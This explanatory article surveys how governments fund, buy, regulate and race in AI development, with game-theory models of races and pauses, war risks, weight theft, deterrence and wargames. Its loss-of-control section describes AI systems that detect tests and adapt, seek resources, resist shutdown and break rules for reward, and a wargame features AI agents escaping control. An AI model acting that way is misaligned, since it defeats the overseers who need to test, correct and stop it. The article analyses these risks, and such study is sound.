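# State actors in AI development and their role in catastrophic risk

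## How states take part in AI development, and the ways that could end in catastrophe

State actors are governments, their agencies and armed forces, and the bodies that act under their direction. They fund research on artificial intelligence (AI), buy and use the results, regulate AI companies and try to hold back rival states. Scholars of international relations and of AI safety disagree about whether this involvement makes a catastrophe more or less likely. The effect depends largely on which role a state is playing, and a large state usually plays several at once.

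### The roles of a state

The most familiar way states take part in AI development is by funding it. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. States also buy and use AI, which can bring them into conflict with the companies that supply it. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Meanwhile, US forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran.

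Governments shape AI partly by choosing not to regulate it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that the Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to win an AI race. A newer idea is for governments to own shares in AI companies. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, according to a Financial Times report relayed in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). The stake would add to the government's fast-growing portfolio of shares in private companies, which the Council on Foreign Relations discusses in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026).

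States also restrict their rivals. The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips to China, though it has loosened the controls several times and now allows exports of Nvidia's H200 chips under certain conditions. States can also steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warned of such theft and judged the leading companies far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers.

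Private companies, rather than governments, build today's frontier models, the models at or near the highest general capability of their time. The most obvious reason is money. US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about thirty-three times the federal figure above. The comparison is rough because the federal figure leaves out defence research and covers only research and development, while the private figure covers all investment, but only a very large defence programme would close the gap. Money matters so much because developers now make progress by training large neural networks on vast amounts of data with vast amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Public money and research drove the advances in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, but Segal argues that in AI, companies hold most of the ability to build new models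 and most of the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses. Governments therefore have to get that knowledge from the companies.

### What the debate is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that President Trump had ordered the term "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) that the legal definition did not change. Official US documents can therefore now use the term for ordinary software, while scholars keep the older meaning.

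They disagree about when such systems will arrive. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the forecast was an even chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and Rendall and colleagues note that the expected dates have quickly moved earlier since then. In the 2025 collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps assumed full AGI would take 15 to 30 years. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people.

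A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm so large that societies would recover slowly or not at all, such as millions of deaths, a tyranny that nobody can remove, or human extinction. Two ideas from the study of war explain why states might knowingly run such a risk. In a security dilemma, a state's efforts to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe, and they respond in kind. The dilemma is worst where nobody can tell defence from attack, and AI is a bad case because the work is done in code, data and private computer clusters that outsiders cannot easily see. The second idea is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, and if superintelligence would provide one, coming second looks intolerable to states.

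Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI between the United States and China would carry three risks: either country could lose the race, it could start a war, and people could lose control of the AI, whichever country was ahead. They regard the last risk as new, because earlier arms races had losers and wars but no weapon that might itself take control.

### Competition and loss of control

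A powerful AI is quicker and easier to build if nobody works to make it safe, so two governments that each badly want to be first have a reason to spend less on safety. They also keep secrets from each other, including what they have learned about safety, and may press developers to loosen restraints. The result could be a system with goals that its makers did not intend and fail to notice in time. If the system is more capable than the people in charge of it, they may be unable to correct or stop it.

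Training can give an AI system goals its developers did not intend. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the behaviour they want but does not determine the goals behind it. Many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training and quite different behaviour afterwards. Testing is an imperfect safeguard because frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes adapt their behaviour. A system could seek resources and resist shutdown without malice or consciousness, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and hard to reach after a shutdown.

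The early steps have better evidence than the late ones. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy under which it might relax its safeguards if others did. He adds that companies had sometimes held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they typically reported days or weeks of external testing. He grants that better testing procedures explain part of the change. This evidence concerns companies, and applying it to governments requires a further argument. Rendall and colleagues make one by comparison with the Cold War, arguing that if officials once preferred nuclear war to defeat, officials might also accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. They add that the least cautious developer can determine the outcome for everyone. A 2020 study counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed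 safety concerns.

Judgments about the final steps have to rely largely on opinion. In the 2023 survey, 40 per cent of researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. Since then, AI systems have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of reward; Rendall and colleagues cite reports from August 2026 on a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This makes the middle steps more credible but does not establish that people would fail to regain control.

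Some people see the same danger as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety, while a country in a close race cannot. He argued that such a lead could also let the United States negotiate an international safety regime. The argument works only if the leader does use its lead that way, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present US administration would. They also ask why China would do nothing while the United States pulled ahead. They think China is not obviously racing to superintelligence now, and that an American race could push it to start.

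### From rivalry to war

In a 1995 paper, the political scientist James Fearon gave a standard account of why states fight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies it to superintelligence. War destroys value, so both sides should prefer a settlement that reflects their strength. In the essay's example, Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville. If each side would also lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, Strongland can expect 0.7 of the prize from war and Weakville 0.1, so any split that gives Strongland between 0.7 and 0.9 is better for both than fighting.

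Two things can prevent a bargain. First, each side has private information about its own strength and a motive to misrepresent it, so they may disagree about the odds. Second, the odds may be about to shift. If Weakville expects Strongland to be unbeatable next year, it must also expect Strongland to demand everything then, whatever Strongland promises today. Weakville is then better off fighting now for a tenth of the prize than waiting and getting nothing.

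AI could worsen both problems. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments might each believe they would win. If AI begins to speed up its own improvement, the balance of power could also shift very quickly, and the side about to fall behind might attack its rival's data centres while it still could. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, such an attack might fail, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Yet the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The two countries also already have a dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a race would aggravate it.

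Automation could also lead to war. Armed forces that fear falling behind hand more decisions to machines, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. If a machine then misses something a person would have understood, or an adversary manipulates it, officials who have come to rely on it may act on the mistake. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) extends this concern to regional wars in which great powers back opposite sides. In these wars, autonomous weapons and shorter decision times could reduce the deniability and slack that once helped patrons restrain their proxies.

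### Deliberate use, and theft

A state could do terrible harm with AI that works exactly as its leaders wish. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and scientists, who can refuse or desert. If a government acquired obedient AI that could replace many of them, its rulers would be freer of that check and could use the AI for mass-casualty weapons, surveillance and repression, or a coup. Rendall and colleagues think it reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and they add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home as well. Losing the AI race would also be most harmful in this scenario, since the winner might use a decisive strategic advantage against everyone else. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI suggests that if AGI let one nuclear power disarm the others, that state could demand tribute or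 annex large parts of the globe.

Catastrophe could also follow if a state steals a model's weights or a careless developer leaks them. Training a frontier model takes enormous compute, but someone with a copy of the weights needs only enough chips to run it. The new holder may have weaker safeguards, or none, and the model may then pass to people with even less to lose. Fearon regards this spread of dangerous abilities as the larger threat to national security. AGI, he argues, could help individuals and small groups, some with unclear ties to states, make biological or chemical weapons. He thinks the United States and China might share an interest in preventing this, but that the peaceful uses of the same systems would make prevention extremely difficult. If spies can copy any breakthrough, theft also makes it harder for one country to keep a decisive advantage, but it leaves more countries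 with the dangerous model.

### Fearon's doubt about nuclear deterrence

Much of the case for racing to AGI, and of the fear of war, assumes that the first country to build it could neutralise its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes on global risks, that whether it could will shape the risks and stakes of the competition. If deterrence still works, there are firm limits on what the country leading in AI can force a nuclear-armed rival to do.

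Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI. Nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea and 7 per cent as many as the United States, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. AGI would undo this only if it made possible either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence.

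A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. If a plan has a thousand independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 37 per cent. The defender can also add decoys cheaply. A missile shield is no more dependable, because a determined enemy can smuggle a bomb into a harbour or city. Fearon concludes that no sudden leap in military power is likely enough to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attack.

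Fearon's critics reply that he is reasoning about an adversary nobody has met. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows that superintelligence might yield a weapon able to disable an enemy's command systems. Both raise possibilities without specifying a mechanism, and Fearon has an answer to every mechanism anyone has specified except mass mind control. The stronger reply is that a government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail may still strike first. Fearon himself accepts that mutual fear in a crisis is a real risk. His argument also doesn't address loss of control, on which he writes that he has no considered views.

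### AI as an aid to peace

Advanced AI might make states less likely to blunder into war. It could help them monitor arms agreements, and Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that it might be less prone than people to the errors and emotions behind many miscalculations. Kreps goes further, arguing that the dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments guess at one another's abilities, and that a fast but visible advance would be safer than a slow and secret one. Rival governments could run simulations with shared assumptions, see how the other side would probably read a blockade or a troop movement, and correct a misunderstanding before it became a crisis.

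The proposal depends on openness between governments. Kreps assumes they can observe roughly how capable each other's systems are, for instance through published evaluations and compute tracking. She concedes that a state may suffer if it opens up while its rival stays secret. This is a serious problem because competition gives each side a reason to hide its capabilities, and Brundage holds that speed itself leads developers to cut corners. Monitoring looks more promising than shared forecasting, since chips and power consumption leave traces that a government can check without trusting the other side's software.

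### What only a state can do

Companies have considerable power because they can set technical standards before regulators act, and Segal notes that they could cut a weak state off from models or compute in a dispute over tax. But a government can compel companies to comply with the law, classify research and punish those who disclose it, wage war, and sign treaties. Brundage's scheme for enforcing safety standards between countries uses several of these powers in turn, starting with access to chips, then tariffs, visa bans and embargoes, and finally the threat of force. The same powers can also make matters worse. For example, secrecy that protects model weights from thieves can also hide an accident from people who might have learned from it.

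The eight cases below concern government choices, and each bears on at least one of the four pathways. Models of a race between states come first because many of the later disputes depend on their logic. The next three cases cover how states direct AI development at home, through a proposed government AGI project, the US government's power over American AI companies, and China's programme. Chip controls, espionage and sabotage are actions states take against one another. The last two cases cover AI in nuclear and military decisions, and attempts to negotiate limits. The United States and China appear most often because, by Segal's figures for May 2025, they together had about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing-cluster performance.

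## Models of an AI race between states

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers have used it to formalize the worry that rivals will build AI carelessly because each wants to be first. Their models are simple enough to check with a pocket calculator and leave out most of what governments do, but they show which assumptions make a race dangerous and which would let states stop racing.

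### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that a lot of later work builds on. Several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

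The winner's safety level, s, then determines the risk to everyone. The AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent risk of disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the race ends before they finish.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning safely. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's safe AI as no better than a disaster. The model excludes higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

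Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The follower can still win if its safety level is more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader's level is s, staying behind is worth s × (1 − e) to the follower, which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe times the value of a rival's success. Cutting just enough safety to overtake is worth the chance that the follower's own AI is safe, which is slightly less than s − 0.2. Overtaking is better for the follower if s − 0.2 is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s being greater than 0.2 ÷ e.

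The leader therefore sets its safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to the maximum of 1. Any further precaution would tempt the follower to overtake, and the leader has no reason to take less because it would win anyway and only add to the risk.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. At this level of enmity, the follower gains nothing from a rival's success, so it will drop every precaution, and the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero, because the follower would rather have a rival's safe AI than risk disaster by racing to build its own.

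### More rivals and more knowledge

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, because it tends to shrink the leader's margin over the runner-up. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is µ ÷ (n + 1). If µ and enmity are both 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average gap from a third to a sixth and raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent.

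The risk also depends on µ, which is high when skill matters much more than cutting corners in developing the technology. Raising µ from 1 to 4 lowers the two-team risk from 67 to about 23 per cent. Governments can do little to change µ directly, though they could favour lines of research in which rushing brings little advantage.

The model's most surprising result is that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. With two teams, µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows neither capability could slightly raise its chance of winning by cutting precautions, but in this example the gain is never worth the extra danger it would face as the winner. A team that knows only its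 own capability cuts precautions if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weaker still. When both capabilities are known, a strong team with a rival just behind it must cut precautions to stay ahead.

However, full information can be safer than private information if skill matters little and enmity is low. And when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

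In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps proposes that rivals make their progress visible to one another, but in the Armstrong model this openness reduces safety. The two claims are compatible because the model does not include war, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder trust. A government that wanted both benefits would have to show rivals its safety work without revealing exactly how far ahead it is.

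### Racing or pausing

In the Armstrong model everyone is already racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object that it therefore does not explain why a country would invest in a race at all. Their report for the American research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. When the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of acceleration, both are more likely to accelerate. When the risks are larger, the countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

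Much of the debate is about whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race. Advocates of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes one as saying, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states face a trust dilemma. In their view, if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, then a race threatens each state with war and loss of control, so a rational state should want a joint halt.

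*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines both games in one model to determine when each applies. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of AI experts. A state that pauses is slower but causes no catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the rival, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C if there is a catastrophe. Unlike in the Armstrong model, C can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be far worse than coming second.

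The threshold is easiest to see when the two states are level and the winner takes everything (W = 1). If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent, under the paper's assumption about how much luck affects the result. Racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The two options are worth the same when C is about 1.6. Above that, a state that expects its rival to pause should pause too.

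A racing rival changes the sum. A state that pauses against it has only an 18 per cent chance of winning, and pausing makes sense only if C is above about 8.9. So there are three ranges for states that are level:

- Below 1.6 both race. The paper calls this Preemption, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 either a joint pause or a joint race is stable, and the outcome depends on trust.
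- Above 8.9 both pause, whatever they expect of each other.

In general, for a state to join a rival's pause, C must be at least (W ÷ r) × q × (1 − exp(−r ÷ σ)) − 1, where r is the risk from racing, q is the rival's chance of winning when both behave alike, and σ is the uncertainty about who will win (0.1 in the example). Doubling σ lowers the two thresholds for evenly matched states to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed then improves a state's chance of winning by less. Cutting W to 0.7 instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

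A lead can make a state more willing to pause and its rival less willing to follow. With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states behave alike. Once C passes about 1.4, the leader should pause even if its rival keeps racing, but the rival should join the pause only when C is above 3.6. Between those two values, the leader holds back while its rival tries to catch up.

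The word "moratorium" is a little misleading here, because the model assumes that someone always wins, even if both states pause, and that a state that pauses builds superintelligence with no risk. The model therefore compares a fast, risky route with a slow, completely safe one. If a pause left some of the risk, it would be worth less and the thresholds would be higher.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would do serious harm. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, and polls, including one in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. They also cite government actions, including the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the national AI safety institutes that followed.

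This is good evidence that worry has spread but weak evidence about C, because polls of public worry do not show how a head of government would weigh extinction against defeat. Almost all of the official steps also date from 2023 and 2024, before the arrival of a US administration that has promised to keep America dominant in AI. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and some of the polling.

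### When states disagree about the risk

The moratorium model assumes that both states face the same C and know it. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to later work, but their formulas can be applied to that case. Suppose that, of two evenly matched states, one puts C at 12 and the other at 1. The more worried state pauses whatever its rival does, while the other races and wins about 82 per cent of the time. The chance of catastrophe is then about 12 per cent, nearly as high as the 15 per cent if both raced. If the more worried state instead puts C at 5, it pauses only if its rival does too, so both race.

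States could also agree on how bad a catastrophe would be but disagree on how likely it is. A state that thinks racing carries a 5 per cent risk, and expects the same gain in speed, should join a pause only if C is above about 6.8, rather than 1.6. In either case, the less worried state largely determines the danger for both.

Mistakes about a rival's beliefs can be just as harmful. Two states that both put C at 5 would prefer a joint pause, but both will race if each believes the other puts C at 1. So learning what a rival fears can help, even though learning how capable it is usually does harm in the Armstrong model. This gives scientists and officials from rival countries a reason to discuss the evidence for loss of control before their governments are ready to negotiate limits.

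### Role-playing games

Games with human players can include the confusion and argument that equations omit. One of the longest-running is Intelligence Rising, which began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and became a more structured tabletop game in 2019. Participants play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Tencent, that all want to build radically transformative AI. Looking back on 43 games played over roughly four years to July 2024, its facilitators reported that races destabilised the simulated world, that players often reached international agreements but struggled to sustain them, and that weak cybersecurity or a sudden crisis could change the course of a game. These findings come from the facilitators' recollections, which an independent party collected, so they are a better guide to what can happen than to how often it would.

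RAND has since run a larger programme of shorter games. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 sessions of about two hours, using nine scenarios. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers the scenario closest to a race between states. Players advise the US president after intelligence agencies report that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for support.

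Over six runs, the players' advice depended on which danger they thought was greater. Those who thought falling behind China was worse than the threat to humanity wanted to hinder China or speed up American work. Those who stressed safety would give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. This amounts to a disagreement about C within a single government. Players also had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were believable, and they wanted the government to have the expertise to find out. Those who believed that being first would bring a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures that would bypass normal government procedures.

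Other exercises have included serving officials, but they simulated crises other than a race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior government officials, about a pandemic that follows the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played Cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In that scenario, criminals were using a government-backed frontier model for cyberattacks. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a simulated National Security Council committee faced a cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped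 control.

These games show how much an official's advice can depend on technical beliefs the official cannot check. They cannot show whether states will race. The Two Moonshots players learn at the outset that China has decided to race, and nobody plays the Chinese leadership well enough to test whether that is likely.

### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. The case rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever alone controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage; a country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some rival is racing or soon will be. Anyone who accepts all four has a strong reason to race. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have also argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before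 authoritarian states do.

Faster AI development might help safety research, because researchers can learn most about controlling powerful systems by studying them, and such systems may do some of the research themselves. The benefits of AGI, such as cures for diseases, would also come sooner.

The Armstrong model provides another argument for racing, because the leader's safety level rises with its lead. At an enmity of 1, widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 80 to 50 per cent. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the same case for a lead that can be used to improve safety, and chip controls on China have a similar logic. But racing may also increase enmity. If a country widens its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, its safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The model also assumes that the leader would use its lead to improve safety, which Aschenbrenner's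 critics doubt.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin their reply by granting all four assumptions. Even a country that learned to make AGI do what its makers intend would have dealt with only one of the five dangers they describe. The others are deliberate misuse, a preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to AI. Protection against these depends on laws, institutions and agreements between states, which take more time than a race would allow.

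They also doubt that speed helps safety research. Much of this research tests models for dangerous abilities or goals, and a test has little value if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails it. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. This is a good answer to the argument that speed helps by providing the powerful systems safety research needs, because researchers also need time to study those systems.

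They also question whether leading the race would let a country dominate its rivals. A small lead may not be enough, and rivals can try to prevent a large one by stealing model weights, copying methods or sabotaging data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could create a large lead, but it would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its own systems, which would leave it with no strategic advantage.

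Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show the effect of these arguments by changing one number at a time in a payoff table. The figures below are one state's payoffs, and their ranking matters more than their size.

| What the two states do | The case for racing | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize | With cooperation and deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
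| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns are prisoner's dilemmas, in which a state always does better by racing. In the third, a state gains nothing by racing alone. The last is a trust dilemma, in which each state does best if neither races. The numbers are the philosophers' judgements, so the table illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it. In particular, the rise from 3 to 5 depends on states being able to make agreements they can check and enforce.

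Even in the last column, a state whose rival is racing gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They argue that no state can be certain of this, since its own choice affects its rival's, and they cite research that found no public evidence, as of 2025, that China was pursuing such a race. They also allow that human extinction might be so much worse than a rival's victory that racing would be a mistake even if the rival races. This view is close to the top range of the moratorium model.

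In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri challenges a narrower version of the case for racing, the belief that a country should drop safety rules to win. He argues that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow development enough to matter, and winning brings more security than deregulation takes away.

The strongest part of Abiri's argument is the evidence on whether leads last. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On a widely used mathematics test, the gap fell from 24.3 to 1.6 percentage points during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted nearly twelve times as much private AI investment in 2024. Abiri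 attributes the catching up to falling costs, openly released models, and researchers who take their knowledge to new employers.

These figures end in early 2025 and cover only released models, so they would not show a lead inside a laboratory. Gaps on a test also shrink when both sides approach full marks. Still, the figures count against any plan that needs a lead of several years.

If quick diffusion keeps any lead from lasting, losing a race is less terrible, which should lower both enmity and the winner's advantage. But small leads are also the most dangerous condition in the Armstrong model, because a leader with a close rival risks losing its lead if it takes precautions. Whether diffusion makes the world safer depends on which effect is larger. Governments that still believed in a decisive prize would feel only the pressure to skip precautions.

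Abiri's evidence that rules do not slow innovation is weaker. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, and a pollution standard for cars is not much like a requirement that a model pass a safety test before release, which is meant to cause some delay. His third point does not depend on whether rules slow innovation. He argues that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation now, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI that nobody can control, and that these harms affect even the country in the lead.

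### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as one decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments can always speed up AI by moving resources away from safety, and their model ignores the tactics of individual firms. Yet the companies that build frontier models have their own reasons to encourage talk of a race, and they may be poor judges of how close it is if they gain from a government's fear of losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued against certain rules, such as limits on the use of copyrighted material, by saying the rules would damage America's chances against China.

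Domestic politics can also lead a government to depart from the national interest as defined in a model. Roussel and colleagues give the example of American presidential elections, which favor policies that produce benefits within four years. The drawbacks of a pause would come before an election, and voters could not see its benefits. Legislators also describe AI development as a race. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, and supporters warned that without it the country would lose to China. The ban did not become law.

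Repeated play could make cooperation easier. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma in the table, a state that races alone gets 4 instead of 3. If the game continues and its rival responds by racing in every later round, the first state gets 2 in each of those rounds. Taking those numbers literally, holding back is better as long as each state values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This works only if each state can notice cheating and the game has a next round. A state that believes it is one step from a decisive advantage has little reason to fear later punishment. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a one-off game in which two countries end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. It then adds repeated play and pre-emptive attack.

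Unlike the teams in the worked example, real governments also do not know how far ahead or behind they are. Roussel and colleagues expect this uncertainty to widen the range in which a pause is stable, which is consistent with the Armstrong model. That would be good for safety levels, but the same uncertainty can also prevent a peaceful bargain, as Fearon argued. A government that overestimates its rival may also cut precautions to defend against a threat that does not exist.

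The moratorium model also simplifies by ending the race when one state builds superintelligence. The loser might continue and build its own, creating another chance of disaster. States may also be competing in more than one race. RAND (2026) describes five related races, including developing AGI, turning AI into military power, and adopting it throughout the economy. A country could fall behind in one and lead in another, which would make any single defeat less final than W = 1 implies.

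Finally, governments have options besides racing and pausing. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third choice, continued development with more attention to safety, but expect it to be rational only in narrow circumstances. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on surviving whatever happens instead of trying to win or to restrict progress. It would make its AI systems more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. If that worked, coming second would be less dangerous, so the country would have less reason to race. The strategy would do much less about a loss of control, which could begin in any country that continued developing AI.

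## The proposal for a government-run AGI project in the United States

Since 2024, several people have proposed or predicted a US government project to combine the work of competing AI companies, as the government did with research on the atomic bomb. Such a merger would change how the country races to develop AI and put very capable AI under the control of a few people.

### From a forecast to an executive order

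The best-known version is *The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected alarming demonstrations of AI to convince officials that AGI was a military technology. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. The companies might work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with it, without literally being nationalised.

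Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a prediction, but he also thinks it is the least bad option. He argues that a startup cannot protect its models from Chinese spies, and that its chief executive should not have sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. Competing companies would also struggle to slow down together if safety work needed more time. He admits that a government project might be incompetent too.

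One objection to the forecast of a government-run project is that most technologies with military uses never had a Manhattan Project. Tanks and missiles depend on steel, electricity and computing, which private firms supply, and governments keep only the last few steps secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls nearly the whole process. If AGI becomes an ingredient in thousands of products, the government can buy it like any other customer and keep its own applications secret. The forecast is more plausible if a newly trained model needs little further work to be used as a weapon.

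In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a government programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence capability" (quoted in Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). A year later, President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The order calls for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but it creates something quite different from what the commission proposed.

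### What the Genesis Mission does

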